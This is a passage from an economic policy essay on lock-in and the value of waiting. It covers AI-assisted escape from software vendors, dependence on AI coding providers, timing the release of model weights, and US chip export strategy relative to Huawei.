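Paying for portability in advance makes less sense if an AI system can rewrite the software when a buyer needs to leave. In the ministry example, suppose this raises the value of committing in the bad case from 20 to 60. At a 70 per cent chance of the good case, committing is now worth 88, compared with 84 for the portable design. Committing is the better choice whenever the chance of the good case is above 50 per cent, down from 83 per cent.

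*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) examines a similar change in business software. Companies that use AI to build their own programs own the code and no longer depend on a software vendor, but they do depend on an AI provider. Klotz expects this new dependence to be weaker in general, because several providers offer comparable systems and companies can move their code between them.

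He also sees limits. AI still struggles to move old systems whose rules nobody wrote down, and these are often the ones a ministry most needs to move. By a common rule of thumb, 60 to 80 per cent of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development. Software vendors can also use AI to add features that make their products harder to leave. And an outside AI provider may see a customer's source code and business plans, unless the customer runs an open model itself and accepts weaker results.

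In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) worries more about the new dependence, which she calls "software production lock-in". An organisation may fit its instructions, tests, internal knowledge and working methods to one AI system. If it then loses that system, its finished programs keep running, but it may struggle to repair or change them. She defines sovereignty by the ability to choose and switch, so a country could use foreign coding systems and still be sovereign if it had others ready.

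Klotz and Schieferdecker both argue mainly from theory, and neither measures how long a company takes to change its coding system. Both views can hold if a company can move its code to another system but not the ability to work on it. A company could check this by asking a second AI system to make a routine change every few months, then running its usual tests. If the second system keeps failing, the company depends on the first more than its ownership of the code suggests. The company also needs staff who can judge the result. Schieferdecker cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure.

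A buyer that plans to use AI to help it leave a supplier should check who controls that AI. If the US government cut off both chip deliveries and access to the best American coding models, a foreign laboratory would have to rewrite its software with whatever model it could run locally.

### When should a supplier wait?

Suppliers can keep their choices open too. A government can delay a chip export, and a developer can hold back a model's weights while it tests them. But a rival may win the customers in the meantime, and that loss can also be hard to undo. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids sunk costs but allows irreversible warming.

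Competition reduces the value of waiting. In economists' models of two equal rivals racing for a market that only the first entrant can win, that value falls to zero. Each rival enters as soon as entry is worth anything, because waiting longer would let the other take the market.

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 50 if the model is safe and a net loss of 100 if it is dangerous, with an 80 per cent chance that it is safe. Publishing now is worth 20 on average. If six months of tests would show whether the model is safe, the developer could publish it only if it is, which is worth 40 on average before subtracting what the developer loses to rivals during the delay. Waiting is then better unless the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe release by more than 25. If the tests can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, waiting brings only the loss to rivals. The case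 for waiting is also weaker if a rival has already published a model with the same dangerous abilities, because withholding this one would prevent little harm.

| Decision | Hard to undo if the supplier goes ahead | Hard to undo if a rival goes first | Case for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights with possible new dangers | The copies, permanently | Little, since many users change models easily | Strong if tests can settle the question |
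| Publish weights no more dangerous than those already public | The copies, but they add little danger | Little | Weak |
| Sell chips | The buyer's computing power, for several years | Software and skills built around the rival's chips | Stronger while the rival has few chips to sell |
| Rent out computing power | Whatever the customer has already done with it | Software and skills built around the rival's chips | Weak, because the supplier can stop later |

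Model developers can lose users quickly, as Meta did to Alibaba, but a better release can win many of them back. Chip buyers take longer to switch suppliers and longer to return. The United States can therefore probably delay chip exports to most countries for a short time now without much risk, since Huawei has so few chips to offer them. The same delay would be riskier in 2029 if Chinese production grows as Bernstein expects.

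It is hard to say when that will change. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on how many of the processors work and how much factory capacity Huawei gives them. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep the number of finished chips well below that. Rhodium expects Chinese cloud companies to have limited capacity to compete abroad through 2030, and it sees this period as the United States' chance to establish itself in foreign markets. The United States would not waste that chance by taking a few months to check who will use its chips, but it might by changing its rules for years, because buyers would then have a reason to prepare for Huawei's chips before they could get them.
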